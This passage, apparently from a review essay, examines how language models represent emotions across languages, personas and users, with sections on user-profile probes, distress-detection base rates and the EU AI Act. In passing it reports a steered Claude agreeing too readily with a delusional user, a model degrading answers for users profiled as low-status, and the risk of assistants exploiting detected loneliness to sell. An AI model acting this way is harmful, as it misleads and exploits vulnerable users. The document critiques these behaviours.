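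Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, compared emotion vocabularies in 2,474 languages. They looked for colexification, the use of one word for two related concepts, as French uses "femme" for both "woman" and "wife". The more languages that used one word for two emotions, the closer together the researchers placed those emotions in a network. The networks varied significantly between language families, and families that were geographically closer tended to have more similar networks. Yet all the families distinguished emotions mainly by valence and physiological activation.

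This result is compatible with both theories. Constructionists also treat pleasantness and activation as common ingredients of emotion, and Ekman never expected emotion words to match emotions perfectly. French speakers can tell a woman from a wife even though "femme" means both, and people whose language has one word for two emotions may likewise still distinguish them. A valence axis shared by all languages in a multilingual model therefore favours neither theory, and the relationships between specific emotions are more informative.

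### An English subspace applied to other languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) make the strongest claim of universality in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, where they report a "universal emotional subspace" in three families of models. They found this subspace, a small set of directions, by calculating the principal components of the models' activations for emotional passages. They then tested it on eight collections of human writing, including English Reddit comments, tweets in English and Spanish, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Hindi short stories, Italian social media comments and French texts for children. The collections cover six languages, although the paper gives the total as five.

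For each emotion, they measured the cosine similarity between its average activation in a collection and its average in the original passages. They also trained linear probes within the subspace to identify the emotion in each text.

| Model | Cosine, English | Cosine, other languages | Probe accuracy, English | Probe accuracy, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.84 | 0.84 | 47% | 40% |
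| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 0.93 | 0.94 | 40% | 45% |
| OLMo 2, base | 0.88 | 0.83 | 42% | 45% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-trained | 0.90 | 0.89 | 47% | 45% |
| Ministral | 0.94 | 0.93 | 39% | 45% |

The subspace seems to work about as well in other languages as in English. But high cosines can also come from whatever all the texts have in common, as Jeong found with unrelated neutral sentences. If the shared part of each average were 2.3 times as long as the emotion-specific part, even fear and joy could have a cosine of 0.84. The table gives cosines only for matching emotions, which are hard to interpret without those for mismatched ones, such as German fear and English joy.

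Reichman and colleagues also checked whether distances between texts stayed the same from one space to the other. As a control, they used maths problems, which should fit an emotional subspace badly. On one measure, Stress-2, a perfect match scores 0. In the instruction-trained Llama model, the maths problems scored 0.28, slightly better than the German plays (0.29) and English news headlines (0.36). A second measure, average distortion, separated the maths problems much more clearly. They scored 29, compared with about 1 for several of the emotional collections. But average distortion was also very high in 71% of the model's layers for both the German plays and the English Reddit comments. The subspace therefore fits some kinds of writing poorly, including some in English.

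In every model except the base Llama, probe accuracy on the English and Spanish tweets from one bilingual collection was exactly 11%, the rate expected from guessing among nine emotions. The same models scored 40 to 66% on everything else. Since accuracy was equally low in both languages, the cause is more likely to be mismatched labels or a technical fault than a difference between English and Spanish. Without that collection, the instruction-trained Llama's average rises to 50% for English and 54% for the other languages.

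How the researchers built the subspace is a larger problem for the claim of universality. They used passages from their earlier study, *Reading with Intent* (2025), in which five language models rewrote English Wikipedia passages in 11 tones. The researchers chose the tones, which included sarcasm and condescension as well as emotions such as anger, fear and envy. One of the five models was Llama 3, a close relative of a model they later tested.

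Applying this subspace to Hindi can show whether English distinctions are useful there, but not whether Hindi has distinctions of its own, because projecting an activation onto the subspace discards everything outside it. According to *BHAAV* (2019), which introduced the labels for the Hindi stories, native speakers began with a standard list of basic emotions and found that some hardly occurred. The final list was anger, joy, sadness, suspense and neutral. Suspense isn't one of the 11 English tones, so the subspace could miss it, though it may be on the list more because the texts are short stories than because they are in Hindi.

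Having native speakers label the texts doesn't remove this problem if they must choose from a fixed list. A more recent collection, ODESIA's *semeval-2025-task11-emotions-es* (2025), was labeled by fluent speakers and created with help from local communities, but it still uses Ekman's six emotion categories.

Reichman and colleagues limit their claim to languages and styles that are reasonably common in a model's training data. Their steering results support that limit. For each emotion, they trained a small module to shift the model's activations so that it would name that emotion. In Ministral, this raised the average success rate on the Hindi stories from 11% to 46%, while every other collection reached at least 81%. In Llama, however, the success rate was 67% on both the Hindi stories and English Reddit comments.

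Other studies find components shared across languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) derived vectors from worked examples of emotion classification in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The vectors pointed in very similar directions, and a vector from one language improved classification in others. However, these vectors may mainly represent the task of naming an emotion, which is the same in all five languages. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) identified neurons that respond to the same emotion in speech across languages. It also cites evidence that people and models differ systematically in how well they recognise emotion in unfamiliar languages, so a model may not rely on the cues that people share.

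### English and Chinese features

Wu and colleagues built separate English and Chinese emotion spaces, which makes any differences between the languages easier to detect. For each of 26 emotions, they used large databases of people's word associations to choose up to ten related words in each language. They collected the sparse-autoencoder features, or learned directions, that those words activated in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

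In an early layer of Gemma, the English space had 8,249 features and the Chinese space 7,947, with 5,662 in common. That sounds like a large overlap, but the autoencoder had only about 16,400 features in total. If the two sets were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

8,249 × 7,947 / 16,400 ≈ 4,000.

The comparison for single emotions is clearer. On average, an emotion had 1,277 features in English and 1,353 in Chinese. The two languages shared 485 of these, compared with about 105 expected by chance, although features that respond to almost any word probably account for some of the overlap. More than 60% of an emotion's features in each language were missing from the other.

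The shared features carry much of the information about valence and arousal. When Wu and colleagues used them to predict human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words, the predictions were about as accurate as those from the full set of features. Accuracy fell when the researchers fitted the predictions to one language and tested them on the other. Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern in vocabularies, which share broad dimensions of emotion but differ in the details.

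However, the 26 categories came from Cowen and Keltner's work in English, and some of the Chinese labels are loose translations. The label for "disgust" is 厌烦, which is closer to "fed up", and the label for "awe" is 敬重, or "deep respect". The label for "entrapment" is 陷阱, or "trap". Some of the differences between the two spaces may therefore come from comparing different concepts.

### Which emotions are close to frustration?

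Ries and colleagues avoided a fixed list by using personal stories in which people described their feelings with phrases like "I feel uplifted". They took the 200 most common feeling words in each of English, Spanish, French and Mandarin, and averaged each word's activations over up to 20 stories. The table shows the words closest to "frustrated" in Qwen3-8B, with their cosine similarities.

| English | French | Spanish |
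|---|---|---|
| annoyed (0.74) | vexé, offended (0.54) | desanimado, discouraged (0.64) |
| irritated (0.72) | énervé, irritated (0.51) | desesperado, desperate (0.60) |
| upset (0.63) | déçue, disappointed (0.49) | angustiado, distressed (0.58) |
| angry (0.63) | désemparé, helpless (0.49) | molesto, annoyed (0.56) |
| furious (0.62) | furieux, furious (0.49) | decepcionado, disappointed (0.56) |

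In English, frustration is close to anger, which goes with confronting someone. In Spanish, it is closer to discouragement and distress, which go with giving up or withdrawing. The other two models that Ries and colleagues tested, Ministral-3 and Gemma-3, show the same contrast, which agrees with earlier linguistic research by Soriano and Ogarkova on what speakers mean by these words. Ries and colleagues group French with Spanish, but the evidence is weaker, because the French words for "furious" and "irritated" are among the five closest to frustration in all three models.

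The stories could explain part of the contrast. Activations depend on the surrounding sentences, so the Spanish result could reflect the subjects that these writers chose. Those choices might differ because of culture, or just because the stories came from different websites.

The models' word similarities also fitted the networks of Jackson and colleagues. English, French and Spanish matched the Indo-European network better than Mandarin did, relative to how well each language matched the Sino-Tibetan network. This difference was statistically significant in all three models, but Mandarin was the only non-Indo-European language tested.

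When Ries and colleagues combined all 800 words, the words grouped largely by language. After the researchers removed the similarity due to shared language, 61 to 81% of translation pairs fell into the same group in the middle layers, compared with 16 to 21% by chance. Two words counted as a translation pair if the model itself translated both into the same English word. This definition makes agreement more likely, since a model that represents two words similarly is also likely to translate them alike.

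English may also influence how models represent the other languages. Ries and colleagues trained probes to predict the valence of French and Spanish words, using either ratings for the original words or English ratings for their translations. The English ratings were easier to recover from the activations. The French result is weak evidence of an English bias because the original ratings didn't come from native speakers, but the Spanish result is more convincing. The English ratings had no such advantage for Mandarin, and in Qwen3 they were generally harder to recover.

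### When a model takes another person's point of view

People who speak the same language can also learn different emotion concepts. Okawa and colleagues tested how Llama 3.1 405B's answers changed when it took the point of view of different social groups. They reused the 20 scenarios that GPT-4o had written for each of 135 emotion words. After each scenario, the prompt added a persona, such as "As a Hindu, I think", and Llama named the emotion.

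| Personas | Different answers, out of 2,700 | Words more common for one persona |
|---|---|---|
| Man and woman | 419 (16%) | Woman: jealousy |
| American and Asian | 531 (20%) | American: embarrassment. Asian: shame |
| Able-bodied and physically disabled | 744 (28%) | Able-bodied: excitement, anxiety. Disabled: hope, frustration, loneliness |
| High and low income | 707 (26%) | High: excitement. Low: happiness, hope, frustration |
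| Aged 10 and aged 30 | 759 (28%) | Aged 10: happiness, excitement. Aged 30: frustration |

For the disabled persona, Llama labeled 26.5% of all the scenarios GPT-4o wrote "frustration", whatever their intended emotion. For the Hindu persona, it often replaced other negative emotions with guilt. Its labels matched the intended emotion more often for men, White people and people with high incomes or more education than for women, Black people and people with low incomes or less education. The match was worst for low-income Black women.

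Some of the changes may mean little, because with 135 words to choose from, a slight shift in probabilities can replace "joy" with "happiness", which counts as a different answer in the table. Testing an irrelevant persona, such as someone who owns a bicycle, would show how many answers change anyway. The results for surprise are also uncertain because only three of the 135 words belong to that category. Llama recognised surprise in 25 of 60 scenarios (41.7%) without a persona and in 4 of 60 (6.7%) with the persona of a Black person.

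Okawa and colleagues compared these results with the answers of 60 people, nearly all of them living in the United States. Black participants and Black personas both tended to mistake fear for anger, while women and female personas tended to mistake anger for fear. But women were more accurate than men, the reverse of Llama's pattern. The sample included only two Asian people, and participants had to choose from six broad emotions, which did not include shame, guilt or frustration. Okawa and colleagues therefore couldn't check whether Asian people see more shame, Hindus more guilt or disabled people more frustration in these scenarios.

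These persona effects are evidence of what Llama associates with each group, and stereotypes in its training data could produce them even if the groups didn't differ. Constructed-emotion theory predicts real differences between people with different upbringings, but a model could still get those differences wrong.

### Does one multilingual model count as independent evidence?

Jackson and colleagues could treat languages as partly separate cases because different communities developed them. A multilingual model learns all its languages with the same parameters, often from text that includes translations. Using one direction for both "fear" and the Spanish "miedo" is an efficient way to predict text in both languages. If a model does this, a result that holds or fails in one language will tend to do the same in the others.

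A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the results for n languages have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With six languages and a correlation of 0.9, which is only an illustration, that comes to 1.1. Testing the same model in more languages would barely help.

A shared direction still suggests that English and Spanish speakers write about fear in similar circumstances, such as before someone runs away or asks for help, because otherwise it would be of little use for predicting text. But it doesn't show that fear feels the same to both groups, or that evolution caused the similarity. Translated novels, shared religions and common dangers could all have contributed. It also can't rule out emotions that only one group recognises, particularly if the researchers looked only for emotions on an English list.

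Training a separate model for each language, without translations, would provide better evidence. Researchers could align two such models using only unemotional words, much as Xing and colleagues aligned vision-language models using ordinary photographs, and then check which emotions match. If basic-emotion theory is right, Ekman's six emotions, which include fear and anger, should match better across languages than equally common emotions outside his list, such as nostalgia or envy. The theory of constructed emotion does not predict this advantage.

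## What do the mismatches mean for an assistant that must read its users?

An assistant can interpret a message as most readers would and still be wrong about the person who wrote it. Most collections of emotional text record perceived emotion, which is what a reader thinks the writer felt, rather than felt emotion, which only the writer can report. The GoEmotions labels used in several studies of language models record perceived emotion. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier collections, only one of which contains emotions that the writers reported themselves.

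### Guessing the writer's own word

Shu and colleagues built a test from about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings with phrases such as "I feel afraid". They hid the emotion words, which covered 251 emotions, and asked 14 language models to fill the gaps. In one post, the hidden word was "afraid". The writer had just won a part in a film, which sounds like a reason to be happy, but the director didn't know the writer had no acting experience.

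The researchers scored each guess in two ways. One score counts only exact matches. The other uses a lexicon that links words to eight basic emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. This score counts a guess as correct if all ten entries match, so "angry" is a correct guess for "furious".

| Model | Same word | Same ten entries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 33.8% |
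| RoBERTa (base) | 31.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o, shown four similar posts with answers | 36.4% | 43.6% |

RoBERTa is small by current standards, with 125 million parameters, but it learned language by filling in missing words. Its score suggests that the task partly depends on knowing which words people usually put in such a gap, whatever their situation. On a sample of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o did as well with an excerpt as with the full post, which was about 1,000 words longer. Five of seven models did significantly worse when asked to reason step by step.

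These figures overstate how badly the models misread people. Someone who writes "thankful" probably wouldn't object to "grateful", yet a model that guesses "grateful" is marked wrong. Shu and colleagues also took 213 posts for which GPT-4o's guess and the writer's word differed according to the lexicon, and asked three emotion experts which word fitted better, without saying which was the writer's. A majority preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. The experts often disagreed (their kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect).

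So a model can satisfy expert readers without finding the word the writer chose. That is reassuring if the aim is a plausible interpretation, but less so for an assistant, because its user is the writer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old models, and newer ones may do better.

### Faces are no shortcut

Facial expressions are too unreliable for a camera to get closer to felt emotion than text does, according to the evidence reviewed in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019). In one meta-analysis of 47 studies and 3,599 people, participants made the expected face in an average of only 19% of emotional episodes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* gives Barrett's estimate that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are not. Software that relied on scowls to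 detect anger would therefore miss about three quarters of angry moments and also raise false alarms.

Professional actors also vary in how they express the same emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021), actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

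Faces still contain information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. The two results are compatible because a pattern can be clear across thousands of videos and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at a given moment.

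Bodily measurements don't reliably show which emotion someone feels either. Barrett's review found, for example, that the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. To check a reading of someone's emotion, researchers usually have to ask the person.

### From mismatch to mistake

Each mismatch between models and people suggests a specific way an assistant could fail the user whose scan wasn't clear, but the evidence of actual harm is stronger for some mismatches than for others.

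Valence separates emotions more clearly than finer distinctions do in most models, so an assistant might register only that the user is upset. If the clinic had lost the first scan, the user might be angry and want to know how to complain, which soothing words wouldn't address. Shu and colleagues found errors of this kind in models' answers, which overused "anxious" and "frustrated" where writers had chosen words such as "panicked", "restless", "irritated" or "disheartened", and weakened feelings, turning "terrified" into "afraid". But the study didn't test whether such errors lead to worse advice. The errors may not come from coarse internal clusters, either, since probes can recover finer distinctions from the same activations.

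The lack of a lasting record of mood is mainly a problem for monitoring. If the user goes on to ask for a lasagne recipe, the fear may barely register in the activations. The assistant can still retrieve it through attention when the clinic comes up again, so the reply need not suffer. A monitor that scores only the latest message would see nothing wrong. One simple remedy is to keep a fading record of the highest score so far:

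m(t) = max(s(t), 0.9 × m(t − 1)),

where s(t) is the fear score for message t. A score of 0.8 would still count as 0.47 after five neutral messages. The rate of fading is a guess about how long fear lasts, however, and a user who has since had good news would stay on record as afraid. Any harm from this mismatch is so far an inference.

Models also represent facts more reliably than other people's beliefs. The user may think "not clear" means the doctors found a tumour, when it could mean the image was blurred. An assistant that answered only from the facts might list sensible questions for Thursday and never address the misunderstanding. The evidence comes from false-belief stories, many of them given to small or old models, rather than from conversations with mistaken users. Kwon found that a model can represent a wish for recognition and still give unwanted feedback. This is closer to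 everyday use, but the messages in that study were also constructed.

Finally, a warm assistant may agree too readily, as Claude did when steered in the conversation with the user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. That could harm a real person with such a belief, but the experiment doesn't show how often warm replies do this without steering. Shu and colleagues similarly worry that an assistant that reads feelings well and seeks approval might avoid suggesting mental health services that the user would find uncomfortable.

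### The profile a model builds of its user

Better evidence of unfair treatment comes from a model's representation of its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of known types. After each conversation, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token. The best probes were 94 to 98% accurate on conversations held back from training.

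To change the profile, the researchers trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence, and steered with those probes' weights. They then asked 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on the user, and steered towards opposite profiles. GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which profile for 93 to 100% of the questions. With the original probes, the figure was only 80 to 93%, so the directions that were best for reading the profile were not the best for changing it.

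Some of the changes were plainly bad for the user. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues put the probes into a dashboard beside the chat window. It showed the model's current estimate of each user attribute with a confidence percentage, and users could correct the estimate and regenerate the answer. Nineteen people tried it while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set the status to low, and got an eight-day one. Three found that answers became more detailed when they set the gender to male. These are single observations from a small, highly educated group, but they show that a hidden profile can make answers worse.

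The probes were less accurate with real people than with invented ones. After six turns, the profile was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. A wrong profile could still explain the model's behaviour. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman.

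The dashboard didn't show emotions, but research from 2026 offers ways to add them, including Claude's other-speaker vectors and Kwon's probes. A model's representation of a user's mood could distort its answers, as its representation of status did. For instance, if a model represents the worried patient as fragile, it might leave out a possible diagnosis that the patient needs to ask about. This is an inference, which researchers could test by steering with the other-speaker vector for fear and checking which facts disappear from the answers.

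### When a probe looks for distress

A company might also use a probe to find users who need help. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations involve serious distress, and the probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would flag 90 of the 100 conversations that involve serious distress and miss 10. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, would be right.

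In general, if p is the share of conversations that involve distress, the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

The result depends as much on where the company uses the probe as on the probe itself.

| Use of the probe, per 10,000 conversations | Right flags | False flags | Share right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, 1% distressed | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
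| Same assistant, stricter threshold (70% sensitivity, 99.5% specificity) | 70 | 50 | 59% | 30 |
| Support service, 30% distressed | 2,700 | 350 | 89% | 300 |

A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct but, in this example, triples the number of missed users. A second check on the 585 flagged conversations could work better if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the same accuracy, it would keep 81 correct flags and about 25 false ones, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two probes trained on similar text would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging someone who is writing a sad story.

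Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the assistant does after flagging someone. If it asks "Are you all right?", 495 people get a slightly odd question, but alerting a relative or the police would be a serious intrusion on them. If readers labelled the test conversations, the 90% and 95% measure agreement with readers, and some users in real distress may never have been counted as distressed.

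### What developers could do instead

The simplest alternative to guessing is to ask. Shu and colleagues point out that a friend or therapist would rarely have to guess a feeling from one written account, because they could ask questions. Asking also lets users say what kind of help they want, which may matter more than the name of the emotion. It works less well for people who have trouble putting feelings into words or don't want to share them, and an assistant that keeps asking would soon become tiresome. Questions also shouldn't delay urgent advice. For example, a user who has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol needs to hear about the danger before being asked about their mood.

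Developers could also have the assistant report how uncertain it is, as Chen and colleagues' dashboard does. Every attribute starts as "unknown", and the user can correct mistakes. Most participants liked having this control, and one said they would rather see the profile than have it stay invisible. But a confidence percentage is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that readings of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The drop in accuracy between invented and real users suggests developers need to check calibration on real conversations.

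Showing users the emotions a model infers could also cause problems. Five participants found seeing the model's inferences about them uncomfortable, and one worried that a wrong guess about gender could reinforce teasing by friends. According to constructed-emotion theory, people use concepts to interpret their own bodily sensations. If that is right, a label such as "anxious: 80%" might influence what the user feels next.

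Finer labels would address the overuse of "anxious" and "frustrated". A developer could require the assistant to distinguish panic from worry, since panic may call for a shorter and more immediate reply. But the experts' disagreements suggest a limit. If three specialists can't agree on which of two words fits a post, training a model to choose between them will partly teach it noise. It makes more sense to add distinctions that change the reply. An assistant replying to the patient with the lost scan would probably find it more useful to know whether they blame the clinic than whether they are "annoyed" or "irritated".

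Training on self-reports is the most direct way to teach a model what writers feel rather than what readers perceive. Giving GPT-4o four examples raised its exact matches from 31.3% to 36.4%, which suggests that models can learn something about how writers describe themselves. Shu and colleagues propose training on Reddit posts in which writers name their own feelings, but haven't tested this. Reddit users are mostly young and male, with many in North America and Europe, so a model trained on their posts might read other people less accurately. The posts also leave out people who are unwilling to name a feeling in public. And the same training would make a model better at detecting feelings that a user hasn't chosen to reveal.

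### Reading feelings in order to exploit them

The main objection to the project is that an assistant could exploit the emotions it recognises. An assistant that recognises loneliness can offer company or advice, but it can also sell a subscription when the user is least able to refuse. Shu and colleagues warn that greater emotional intelligence could make models more persuasive and more able to manipulate vulnerable people. Seven of the 19 people who tried the dashboard had concerns about privacy, including three who worried about targeted advertising.

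The monitoring example suggests that crude readings of users can be good enough for manipulation long before they are good enough for care, so a system's errors may not protect users from being exploited. A seller who sends an offer aimed at distressed people to all 585 flagged users loses little on the 495 who ignore it. A counsellor with the same list has to find the 90 who need help and avoid alarming the rest.

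An assistant needs to infer some feelings to answer a frightened person sensibly, and the model forms representations of emotion whether or not anyone installs a probe, so banning all such inference would be a poor solution. Developers have more control over what happens to the readings. A reading that affects only the next reply is less dangerous than one that a company saves, links to an account and passes to advertisers. Showing users their profiles also helps, because they can object to what they see, but a lonely person who sees "lonely" on a dashboard may still be swayed by a well-timed offer.

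### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, posture or heartbeat. Biometric data includes the rhythm of someone's typing but not the content of written text.

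An employer's chat assistant could thus legally infer from an employee's words that they are miserable, but not from how hard or fast they type. The Act's reasons for the ban don't explain this distinction very well. It cites the unreliability of emotion recognition and the imbalance of power in workplaces and schools, and both problems can arise with text. One argument for the distinction is that a ban that included text could also catch harmless tools, such as software that checks the tone of an article.

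The Commission reads the other terms broadly. "Workplace" includes job interviews and home offices. A school may not require its students to use a language app that infers their emotions. A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its workers'. The medical exception is narrow, so software that checks employees' faces or voices for burnout or depression remains illegal, even if the employer wants to help. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may warn a tired driver.

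The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, says it is still unclear whether the ban covers a tool whose main purpose is something else, such as software that transcribes meetings and also infers emotions. The Forum also finds it uncertain how the ban applies to moods and intentions.

Outside work and education, systems that infer emotions from biometric data are legal but count as high-risk, and anyone who uses one must tell the people it is used on. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). *Part 2* (2026), the law firm William Fry's commentary on the draft guidelines, gives the example of a video game that tells players in a pop-up before play begins that it tracks their emotions.

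The definition depends on the source of the data, not on the method, so a probe that reads fear from a model's activations would presumably fall under these rules if the user is speaking but not if they are typing. Most of the probes and vectors researchers have found in language models work on text.

Other rules still apply to typed conversations. Data protection law covers personal data of every kind, and in 2022 Hungary's data protection authority used it to order Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities don't require biometric data either. They could cover an assistant that used a typed admission of loneliness to sell something, if the case met their other conditions.
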